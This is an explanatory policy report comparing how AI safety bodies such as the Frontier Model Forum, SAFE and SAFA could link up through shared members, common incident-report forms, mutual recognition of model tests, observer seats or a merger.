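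Under mutual recognition, a developer that has passed one body's test doesn't have to repeat it for another. This is safe only if the second body sees the conditions and full results of the first test, not just the score. A jailbreak test of last month's model, with ten attempts and no tools, is weak evidence of how a newer model that can browse the web would respond.

According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, Appia, a standards initiative that OpenAI supports, will turn international standards into practical criteria for assessing AI systems, so that outside assessors produce evidence that others can reuse. If SAFA and another body both adopted those criteria, each could check the other's evidence instead of taking its certificate on trust.

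Recognition also removes a second chance to catch a mistake. Suppose one body's test misses 10% of dangerous models and another's misses 30%. If every model must pass both, and the tests fail independently, only 3% of dangerous models get through. With full recognition, developers can choose the easier test, and up to 30% get through. Governments face a similar problem when they accept each other's security certificates for computer products under an arrangement called the Common Criteria. Since 2014, they have done so mainly for less demanding evaluations or for requirements they have written together. AI bodies could recognise each other's routine tests but repeat those for biological weapons or loss of control.

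Observer seats let one body follow another's work without a vote. In GPAI, businesses, trade unions and civil society groups contribute to the main working meetings but don't take part in decisions. Countries with pending applications may also attend meetings by invitation. These arrangements work well for policy discussions. In the FMF's private channel, an observer would learn nearly as much as a member, so denying it a vote would not protect the other companies' secrets.

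### Which links the present bodies could adopt

In its February 2026 update, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) said it wanted to make its practices work with other reporting channels as these appeared, and to build additional secure channels for industry and governments. These steps and its planned trial of sharing with outside developers would allow a common report form and a limited exchange of warnings with SAFE. A full merger would be very different, because most of the alliance's members could not meet the FMF's capability criterion.

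TinyFish found that SAFE's draft doesn't provide an independent holder for raw reports. Until it does, the FMF would be wise to send only descriptions of incidents and withhold the jailbreaks.

SAFE would be easier to connect to than the FMF, because its rules are still open to comment. The Linux Foundation intends its processes to apply equally to open and proprietary systems, which would matter to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Virtualization & Cloud Review, SAFE's proposed membership also includes standards organisations, so SAFA could apply as one. The draft offers observer places only to government agencies, but a short amendment could extend them to other coalitions.

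| Link | FMF | SAFE | SAFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared members | Already has them, through Microsoft and Amazon | Would probably inherit them from the alliance | Its three planners all belong to the FMF |
| Common report form | Fits its stated aims | Could add one to the draft now | Fits its plan to write reporting rules |
| Recognition of tests | Has no certificates to recognise | Could reuse others' tests in its guidance | Best placed, once it has standards |
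| Observer seats | No published provision | Government agencies only | Undecided |
| Full merger | Would need a new admission rule | Too early | Most plausible with the FMF |

SAFA has the most to gain from mutual recognition. It could accept SAFE's report form, as well as auditors that another body had already examined. The three companies could write this into its founding rules before any auditor or developer had an interest in keeping the systems separate.

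The three companies could also give SAFA's work to the FMF instead of founding a new body. They hold half the seats on the FMF's board, so they would need only one more vote if the board decides by simple majority. According to 李, a person who had worked with the FMF doubted that new organisations of this kind necessarily solve the problem, and said companies and policymakers sometimes create them in response to public worry.

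Meta would be the main difficulty, because Mark Zuckerberg thinks each company should answer for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). A merged body that let members opt out of the standards could keep Meta in the exchange of warnings it has already joined. The other five could then adopt common tests without waiting for Meta.
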